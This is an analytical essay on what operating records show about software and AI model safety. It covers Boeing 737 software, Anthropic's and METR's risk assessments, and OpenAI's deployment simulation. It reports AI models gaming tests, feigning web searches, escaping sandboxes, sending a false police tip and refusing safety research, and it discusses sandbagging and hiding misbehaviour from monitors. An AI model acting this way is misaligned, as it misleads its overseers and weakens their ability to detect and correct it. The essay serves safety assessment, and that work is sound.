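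Littlewood and Strigini doubt that software works this way. A mechanical engineer can, within limits, choose how reliable a part will be by setting its dimensions. A software designer has very little such control, partly because a program's output can jump when its input changes slightly. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that nobody can rely on continuity when validating software. Programs fail because of particular combinations of events that are hard to foresee, not because a measurable stress gets too high. People also tend to use software for radically new systems, and earlier successes provide little information about those.

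Small changes to the code can have abrupt effects too. Suppose the pump maker starts rounding pressure readings to one decimal place instead of two. The pumps would seem to run exactly as before, but the two readings would be equal about ten times as often. At a plant where 1 pair of readings in 50,000 used to stop the pump, 1 in 5,000 would now stop it.

Keeping software changes small still has some value, because engineers can sometimes show that a change can't affect certain parts of a program, and the old record then still applies to those parts. Showing this is much harder for an AI model, because further training adjusts numbers throughout it. But each adjustment is usually slight, and a model's behaviour might change more smoothly than a conventional program's.

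Small risks also add up over many releases. If each release has a 1% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the chance that at least one of 20 releases introduces one is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%. Splitting the same work into 40 releases with a 0.5% chance each doesn't help, since the overall chance is still 18%. Smaller steps reduce the danger only if halving a change more than halves its risk, or if people use each version long enough to find its faults before the next one arrives.

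### What a run of good releases predicts

Littlewood and Strigini's formula for development methods gives one answer to how much past releases show. Let $p$ be the unknown chance that a release is good, and suppose an observer starts with no idea what $p$ is, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of $n$ good releases in a row is $p^n$. Averaging over $p$ gives the chance that the next release is good too:

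$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After six good releases, the chance that the seventh is good is 7/8. By the same method, after $n$ good releases, the chance that the next $m$ are all good is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$.

| Good releases so far | Chance that the next is good | Chance that the next six are all good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 25% |
| 6 | 88% | 54% |
| 17 | 95% | 75% |
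| 98 | 99% | 94% |

As with the aviation record, the number of releases matters, not the hours of use. More hours can make the observer surer that all six releases were good, but the record still covers only six releases.

A 1 in 8 chance of a bad release is far too high for anything dangerous, and most people would find it too pessimistic for a minor update. The formula treats the seventh release as a new product of the same method and doesn't account for the possibility that most of it is identical to the sixth. An assessor who wants to count that overlap as evidence needs a way to state how similar the two versions are.

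### Claims that a new version is no worse

One way to carry a record over is to state a probability that the new version fails no more often than the old one. Salako and Zhao describe work from 2020 that uses such a claim in conservative Bayesian inference. The work covers a new system that replaces an old one in the same setting, and an unchanged system that moves to a new setting. In both cases the assessor has a record from the old situation and some reason to think the new one is no worse.

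A short calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose an assessor is 98% confident that the old version meets its requirement and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. If both beliefs are true, the new version meets the requirement too. The beliefs can be wrong in at most 2% and 10% of cases, so the chance that both are true is at least

$$0.98 + 0.90 - 1 = 0.88.$$

More use of the old version can raise the 98% towards 100%, but it can't raise the result above 90%, because it doesn't reduce the doubt about what the programmers changed.

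The 90% therefore needs its own evidence, which could come from a review of every changed line, from running both versions on the same inputs, or from the maker's history. If six earlier updates were all no worse than the versions they replaced, the formula gives a probability of 7/8 that the next one will be no worse either, and the assessor's confidence in the new version is at least 85.5%.

A short trial of the new version is a good check for obvious damage, but it is nearly useless for rare faults.

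"No worse" also has to mean no worse in the respect that matters, because a new version can fail less often overall and still fail dangerously on an input that the old one handled well. Airbus meant the L104 software to make the A320 safer, but it handled a flipped bit worse than the older software did.

### Airlines that kept the older 737 software

In the autumn of 2026, several American airlines refused a new version of the Boeing 737's flight management system software and kept one they already knew. The system, which GE Aerospace developed for Boeing, handles navigation and is separate from the MCAS software involved in the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The new version is the system's fourth major update since 1997, according to *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026).

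The fault that drew attention can appear after pilots abandon a landing. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* describes it as occurring in rare circumstances, when the crew misses a precision approach flown with the autopilot engaged and then makes a change. TechSpot's *Southwest and United don't want Boeing's newest 737 MAX software* (2026) specifies that the change is to the aircraft's planned route. The automated navigation may then stop working properly, and until the pilots restore it, they have to fly without some autopilot functions. This adds to their workload at low altitude, sometimes in bad weather.

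Boeing first heard of the problem in November 2024 from the Canadian airline WestJet. (The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* says it arose on a test flight, whereas Ostrower says it arose in operation.) Boeing decided at first that the report didn't meet its standard for a safety review, and it told other operators only in late August 2026. According to KSL's *Boeing flags 737 MAX software glitch affecting landing navigation feature, WSJ reports*, Boeing reminded them of existing procedures for handling the problem safely and said its engineers were working on a permanent correction. TechSpot reports that Boeing planned to release the correction in early 2028 but hoped to do so sooner.

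Boeing went back to older software to keep deliveries moving, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* (2026). Southwest and United asked Boeing to deliver new aircraft with the earlier software. Southwest, United, Alaska and American all said that none of the aircraft they were flying used the new version.

The FAA reviewed the fault and decided on October 2 that it was not a safety risk, because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are clear. Ostrower reports that the airlines had already avoided the new version for years because of numerous glitches, and preferred one that came out nearly a decade ago. The older version presumably has faults too, but after so many flights, crews have probably met most of the ones that matter in ordinary flying.

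For the airlines, this is a sensible use of an operating record. They had to choose between two versions, and could do so without showing that either meets a numerical target. One had a long record, the other had known defects and a much shorter record, and the FAA's finding isn't a reason to prefer the second.

Nobody knew how long the new version's operating record was. TechSpot notes that airlines don't have to tell Boeing when they update cockpit software, so Boeing was still trying to work out how many aircraft had the new version. Dividing the number of reported failures by the hours of all 2,422 aircraft of the two main MAX models in service would make the new version look much safer than it is, because most of those hours may well have come from aircraft with other software.

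Refusing an update also slows the discovery of its faults. Suppose a trigger condition arises once in 100,000 flights on average. If all 2,422 aircraft use the new version and make five flights a day, the condition should arise about once every eight days. If only 50 aircraft use it, the condition should arise about once every 13 months. Each airline is better off letting others go first, but if they all wait, the new version never builds up the record that would justify adopting it.

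Some airlines may not be able to choose the older software. The FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026 with the newer software installed, and FAA rules generally require new aircraft to match the approved configuration. TechSpot reports that it was unclear whether Southwest could get its MAX 7s with the older version.

### Anthropic's continuity argument

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has made the most explicit argument for carrying a record over from one AI model to the next. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Sabotage here means using wide access inside an organisation to tamper with its systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The main worry is a model with "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", one that consistently pursues harmful aims across many situations and tries to keep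 them secret.

The first part of the argument concerns earlier models. People had used them very widely, including for fairly high-stakes work, and the immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, wrote code on Anthropic's own research systems. If any of these models had been pursuing such goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs. It saw none, so it infers that its usual training methods tend not to produce such goals.

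The second part concerns the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers the two models similar enough in training and capability that a dramatic change in goals is very unlikely. A more modest change, such as goals that are only slightly harmful or only partly consistent, would probably have shown up in testing. Littlewood and Strigini reject this kind of continuity argument for conventional software, so it needs some evidence that small changes in training have small effects.

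Researchers at Anthropic have deliberately trained misaligned models and found that small changes to the normal training process didn't readily produce a model with consistent or well-hidden harmful goals. In one experiment, they used heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, then needed further intensive training to stop it from readily revealing it. Another model, which had learned to cheat on its training tasks, misbehaved more generally but inconsistently, without any single goal.

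These experiments are encouraging about consistent hidden goals, but less so about continuity in general. In the model that learned to cheat, a fairly narrow lesson had broad effects. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, made the model sycophantic. The experiments mostly used models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, all less capable than Opus 4.6.

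Anthropic says its argument can't show in advance that all future models will be safe. The argument applies only when a similarly trained predecessor has been widely used and isn't dramatically less capable, and when serious efforts to find warning signs have found none. Someone could also corrupt the training data, which might change a model's goals even if nothing else about it changed. And a model might conceal its goals for many months after release, though Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models at this level.

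Anthropic also uses the old record to check its tests. Undesirable behaviour seen in use, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to write code tailored to pass particular tests, had generally shown up before release. Anthropic takes this as evidence that its testing is reasonably thorough for ordinary problems. It names one near-exception. Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with safety research for dubious reasons, and the UK AI Security Institute, not Anthropic, discovered this before the public release.

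Besides citing continuity, Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 directly, argued that the model couldn't have hidden such goals from the tests, and relied on monitoring to limit any damage. It rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

Without that other evidence, the rating would be hard to defend. Anthropic lists 17 models or model families from before Opus 4.6. If all 17 were free of dangerous goals, the $(n+1)/(n+2)$ formula gives a 1 in 19 chance that the next one has them. That estimate is generous, because the oldest models were too weak to pursue any elaborate plan and so provide little evidence about a model that could. If only the last six are comparable, the chance is 1 in 8. To justify "very low", Anthropic needs either the direct tests or a strong case that Opus 4.6 is nearly the same as Opus 4.5.

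### METR's doubts about the size of the step

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that case in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. The report makes the same argument. METR also had access to unpublished details of the model's training.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible. But it considers the changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 large enough that "we can't draw strong alignment assurance from Opus 4.5's behaviors". It asks Anthropic to support the claim of similarity with evidence, such as earlier experiments in which changes of similar size had little effect on how well a model behaved. METR classes this as a minor issue that is very unlikely to alter the main conclusion.

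METR's own tests suggest that some behaviour changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found that Opus 4.5 cheated in five runs and Opus 4.6 in 19. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably more than twice as often as Opus 4.5. METR warns that it didn't test the two models under identical conditions, and cheating on a test is very different from sabotage. Still, the apparent increase weakens an argument that the versions are much alike.

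In terms of the earlier calculation, METR accepts the 98% but questions the 90%. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because details of the changes are commercially sensitive. Anthropic removed some of them from the public version, and METR reworded one of its points to reveal less about the changes in scale and training.

METR also relied on an operating record, but it was the new model's own. METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Using this record requires no assumption that the new version is similar to an earlier one, but the record is short. By the even-odds rule, a few weeks without a major incident give only even odds of a few more, so they are mainly evidence against frequent or obvious problems.

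### A larger step, and a higher rating

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covers Claude Mythos Preview, which was significantly more capable than any model before it and particularly good at programming and finding security flaws. Anthropic gave the continuity argument less weight because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. It thought the argument still provided some evidence, because the aspects of development most relevant to a model's goals had changed less. It also placed less trust in its experiments with deliberately misaligned models, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than the models used in them.

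Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk was higher because the model was better at getting around restrictions and people let it work with less supervision, even though in testing it appeared to be the best-aligned model Anthropic had released. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security during development, and said that the same standard of care wouldn't be good enough for more capable models.

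In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". The change shows that Anthropic didn't just carry a favourable rating over from each model to the next, which is the most obvious way to misuse a continuity argument. The ratings are too coarse to show whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tenfold.

An old model's record provides the least evidence about a new model after a large jump in capability, which is when the developer most needs that evidence. When the new model is only slightly better, the old record is most relevant, but there is also the least reason to worry. After a large jump, the developer may also restrict the new model's release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The new model then builds up its own record slowly, from a small group of customers whose use may not resemble the public's.

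### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The inputs in an old version's record may carry over to a new version even if the old version's successes don't. They show what people ask for, which provides an estimate of the operational profile, and running the new model on the old conversations reveals which inputs it handles wrongly.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed anything that identified the user, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

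Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations that people had with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. For the newest version, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated their software after the release. They made the forecasts for the earlier versions in retrospect.

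They compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time across all categories. The existing tests cover only forbidden content. In those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the existing tests 54%, close to chance. The difference makes sense, since prompts chosen because they made an old model misbehave are a poor sample of what people will ask a new one.

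The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on the average score that Williams and colleagues had chosen beforehand.

The no-change forecast is the continuity argument in numerical form. The simulation was closer to the truth than this forecast in only three of the nine categories whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the 11 whose rates changed by more. Before a release, nobody knows which categories will change. More than half changed that much between two versions of one product, though changes in use may explain some of this, since rates often varied as much during the life of a single version.

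One of the simulation's forecasts was far too low. It predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Calculator hacking is OpenAI's name for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

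More conversations wouldn't have fixed this. A behaviour with a true rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would almost never appear only once or twice in a sample of that size by chance. When Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from the period when it was in use, they found that most of the error came from differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones. If the simulated surroundings had matched the real ones perfectly, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They mainly blame a technical mismatch that they have since corrected, but they have yet to show that the correction works on another release.

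The surroundings are hardest to imitate when a model acts on other systems. A programming assistant may make hundreds of calls to outside tools in one session, and the results depend on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model invent the tools' responses, with help from the original session and a copy of the code from that time. When a model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have that help, the figure was only 11.6%.

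Older conversations also give less accurate forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. That is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy for such old data, so outside researchers can make rough forecasts without a company's records. But all these tests used ordinary chat, and a model with new abilities may attract requests that nobody made before.

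### Misbehaviour too rare to appear in the sample

Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. If OpenAI replays a million conversations with the new model, the chance that the failure appears even once is under 10%. If users then have a billion conversations with the model, the expected number of such failures is about 100.

A simulation that finds no failures can therefore still miss rare ones. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had been replays with one model, and none had produced a certain failure, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 2.3 per million conversations, or 2,300 in a billion. When Williams and colleagues looked for entirely new kinds of misbehaviour, they set the detection threshold at about 3 cases per 100,000, or 30,000 in a billion. This sensitivity is adequate for calculator hacking, which is a nuisance,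 but not for a failure that could kill someone.

The old model's record is much longer, but it comes from a different model. A billion conversations without a certain failure would put the old model's rate of that failure below 3 per billion, while a million clean replays would put the new model's rate below 3 per million. A developer who wants to claim the stricter figure for the new model has to justify the thousandfold difference with the continuity argument that the two models are alike.

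The evidence from common misbehaviour gives only weak support for carrying a record over to a new version. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so one of the three version changes in the study introduced a new misbehaviour common enough to notice. An automated search of the replayed conversations would have found it before release, which is a point in the method's favour. Nobody knows whether new versions introduce rare and dangerous behaviours about as often, because the study could count only behaviours common enough to measure.

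Errors in the simulated surroundings would also be harder to discover. OpenAI learned that its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low because many real cases soon appeared. If it underestimated a catastrophic failure by the same factor, forecasting one in 10 million conversations when the true rate was about one in 480,000, it might not discover the mistake until the catastrophe happened.

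Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for that choice. This could help a great deal. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, but only in a recognisable type that makes up one conversation in 1,000. Within that type it occurs once in 10,000, so replaying a million conversations of that type should produce about 100 failures. But the developer has to know which type to choose, and old conversations of that type have to exist. They won't exist if the failure involves something that no earlier model could do.

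## Whether failures would have been noticed

The calculations so far mostly assume that somebody notices every failure. But an operating record contains only the failures that people detected and reported, so a clean record doesn't show that there were none. As with unreported pump failures, if people notice each failure with probability $d$, the 95% limit after $n$ clean uses rises from $3/n$ to $3/(nd)$. The $n$ uses then provide only as much evidence as $nd$ clean uses would if every failure were noticed. The table shows the effect for a billion clean uses. Its last column gives the average number of unnoticed failures if the true failure rate equals the limit.

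| Share of failures noticed | A billion uses count as | Upper limit on the failure rate | Unnoticed failures at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 billion | 3 per billion | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 million | 30 per billion | 27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 3,000 per billion | about 3,000 |
| None | 0 | no limit | no limit |

For many engineered products $d$ is close to 1, because a stopped pump or engine is hard to miss.

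Errors in an AI model's answers can go unnoticed because people often ask about things they can't check themselves. If a model summarises a lease and leaves out the clause on repairs, the tenant goes away satisfied. The tenant may discover the omission three years later, when the roof leaks, but even then probably won't think of telling the AI company. Some faults surface quickly, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did in April 2025, but that one appeared in ordinary conversations where anybody could see it.

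A record therefore has a different $d$ for each kind of failure. A record of a billion conversations can tightly bound how often a model crashes but barely bound how often it gives bad tax advice.

### Imperfect judges of correctness

Tests have the same weakness. Someone or something has to judge whether each output was right, and software testers call this judge an oracle. Littlewood and Wright pointed out that an imperfect oracle weakens the evidence from testing. A long run of passes may mean that the program is good, or that the oracle can't recognise the program's mistakes. The $3/n$ bound and the calculations by Salako and Zhao both assume that every outcome was judged correctly.

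Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that a program fails once in 10,000 runs, and otherwise it never fails. The assessor also sees a 5% chance that the oracle is blind to these failures. The program then passes a million runs. A bad program with a working oracle would have produced about 100 reported failures, so that combination is out. The chance that the program is bad is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 4.8\%,$$

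and further passes won't lower it. The same million passes raise the chance that the oracle is blind from 5% to 9.5%, because a blind oracle passes everything and a working one passes only good programs. So an assessor who sees a very long clean record should trust the oracle a little less than before.

Engineers can test the oracle by planting known failures among the outputs. If they plant 300 and the oracle catches all of them, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of failures like those. The test can't cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, because engineers can't plant them.

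The distribution of misses also matters. If a monitor misses 20% of failures at random, a fault that causes ten failures has only about a 1 in 10 million chance of going completely undetected. Another monitor might also miss 20% overall, but because it detects every failure of four equally common kinds and none of a fifth. Failures of the fifth kind can then recur for years without appearing in the record. Software monitors are probably closer to the second case, because a design fault in the monitor gives every copy the same blind spot.

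AI companies now use models to judge other models, as OpenAI did when it graded replayed conversations. Models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, so a judge may miss the errors of a model from its own developer. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents also mislabelled transcripts in ways that would affect what happened later, which is worse than making unintentional errors.

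Human reviewers also make mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's automated monitors flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when real failures are rare. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, and a dangerous failure occurs in one conversation in 10 million, reviewers see about a thousand false alarms for each real failure.

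The fractions kept at successive stages multiply. Suppose a company logs 95% of use, reviews a tenth of the logs, flags 80% of the failures in them, and upholds 70% of those flags. Then $d$ is about 5.3%, and a billion clean uses count as about 53 million. Most of the loss comes from reviewing only a tenth of the logs.

Anthropic has described a gap at that stage. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment, Anthropic searched its own past runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and that Anthropic didn't notice until this search. A sample that works well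 for finding common misbehaviour can easily miss incidents this rare. If each incident took place in a single run, a random 1% sample of the runs would have had a 3% chance of including any of the three, and a 10% sample would have had a 27% chance.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case in which $d$ was zero. Its models run with classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block any that would help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

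The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer received the traffic. The two protections were not independent, much as duplicated controllers are not independent when one error in their specification can disable both.

The 133 million exchanges supported no limit on the rate of dangerous misuse, although the $3/n$ formula would have put it below about 2.3 per 100 million if anyone had cited them as a clean record. Anthropic's February risk report, published while the gap was open, listed real-time classifiers among its protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible". The assessment left out the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since changed its rating of the February risk to low.

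The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could recover some of the missing evidence. It had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message the contractors had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

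If that review would have caught half of all real misuse, the 133 million exchanges count as about 66 million, which is a respectable record. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk in the real world, partly because most of the conversations were short, and the review mostly supports this. The evidence is weaker for the red-teaming transcripts. A check of 30 of the 378 found no genuine misuse, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with nearly 10% of the 378, or about 35 transcripts, being genuine misuse. Anthropic says that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors.

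Anthropic concluded from the gap that "there is an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right. An outsider told Anthropic about a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, and for roughly two weeks the models included Claude Mythos Preview, again without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but the access had been open for several weeks by then.

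### A false tip to the police

Even a failure that reaches an outsider can take months to enter the record. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays reports that Anthropic discovered it more than two months later and that it doesn't seem to have diverted any police resources. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay unacceptable.

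In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes several kinds of unintended action on real websites, some run by government agencies, and judges that the cases identified to date had minimal impact. For assessing the value of an operating record, the delay in recognising failures matters more than the harm they caused. In one case, a model working on Anthropic's own task sent a tip to a recipient who had good reason to care whether it was true, but neither Anthropic nor the recipient recognised it as an AI failure at the time.

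If failures of some kind take about 80 days to be noticed, the last 80 days of any record provide almost no evidence about them. A model in use for 100 days then has about 20 days of usable record, and AI companies often replace a leading model within months. When METR took reassurance in March 2026 from Claude Opus 4.6's few weeks of public use, it referred only to major incidents, and such a short record can support little more than that.

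### Poor work that looks finished

A model can also do a task badly and hand in something that looks like an honest attempt. Suppose a model quietly holds back on safety research. It completes 16% of a set of hard coding tasks when the instructions present them as ordinary work, but 10% when presented as safety research.

A gap like this would be hard to see, because the model leaves 84% of the items unfinished even when it isn't holding back. One unfinished item of safety research therefore multiplies the odds of deliberate underperformance by only 0.90/0.84, or about 1.07. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between completion rates of 10% and 16%, an experimenter would need roughly 500 independent items with each kind of instruction. Ordinary users are unlikely to run that comparison, so their record would look like that of a model that sometimes struggles with hard problems.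 If the model openly refused the work instead, users could count the refusals.

### A system that behaves well because someone might catch it

In most of these cases $d$ depends on the people and programs monitoring the system, but it can also depend on the system itself. A worn bearing in a pump is as likely to fail when monitored as when not, so monitors that cover 99% of the pump's operation catch about 99% of its breakdowns. Now suppose a model would misbehave in some situations, but not when it judges that someone might find out. If it judges well, all its misbehaviour falls in the unmonitored 1%, and $d$ is close to zero despite the 99% coverage. The model might also not misbehave at all until its circumstances change, in which case the record up to then contains no failures to notice.

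A well-behaved model and one that conceals its failures would both produce a clean record, so a clean record isn't evidence for one over the other. Suppose an assessor gives an 89% chance to good behaviour, 10% to open misbehaviour and 1% to concealment. A long clean record rules out open misbehaviour, which raises the chance of concealment slightly, to 1/90, or about 1.1%.

In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argued from continuity with earlier models, but conceded that a model might decide the risk of discovery was too great and so do nothing harmful, or do only harmful things that stay unnoticed for many months after release. In that case, Anthropic wrote, a lack of concerning behaviour in high-stakes use "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment".

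Anthropic nevertheless considered this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Its main reason was that those models weren't good enough at concealment to hide a consistent harmful goal across so much use. A model that tried would have slipped up sometimes, and the slips would have served as a warning. A limited examination of the models' internal workings gave Anthropic some further reassurance.

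A large record does help expose a concealing model that sometimes slips. Let $s$ be the chance that the model slips in any one conversation, and let $d$ now be the chance that somebody notices a slip. The chance of a clean record over $n$ conversations is about $e^{-nsd}$.

| Chance of a slip per conversation | Slips noticed in a billion conversations, if people notice 1 in 100 | Chance of a clean record |
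|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

A billion clean conversations are very strong evidence against the model in the top row and almost no evidence against the model in the bottom row. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how good its models are at concealment. The clean record can't show how good they are, and this may change with each more capable model. Anthropic's stated confidence covered models at or below the level of Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview.

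The kind of harm also matters. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) found strong reassurance against plans that would require evading detection reliably for a long time, but less against one-off actions. If people have a 5% chance of noticing each step, they will almost certainly notice at least one step of a 200-step plan, but they will miss a single harmful act 95% of the time.

The record can't show how well a model conceals things, so Anthropic tests for it. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic's models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong abilities of this kind might recognise. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that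 its models may be better at concealment than it believes. According to Mowshowitz, it also acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail.

METR reviewed this evidence in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

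They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. (Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.)

Outsiders can also miss failures that were noticed but not disclosed. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic asked one of its models to check the draft against internal documents. The Next Web reports that the model objected that an incident it considered among the most informative about alignment had been completely redacted, and that Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair.

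If METR is right about the monitoring, Anthropic's $d$ is lower than it appeared, and its clean record is correspondingly weaker evidence of safety. METR's reason for accepting the low rating depends less on what the monitors catch, but it will stop holding as models improve. A model that can do catastrophic harm is also more likely to be able to hide its intentions, so the clean record would be weakest as evidence about the models for which evidence is most needed.
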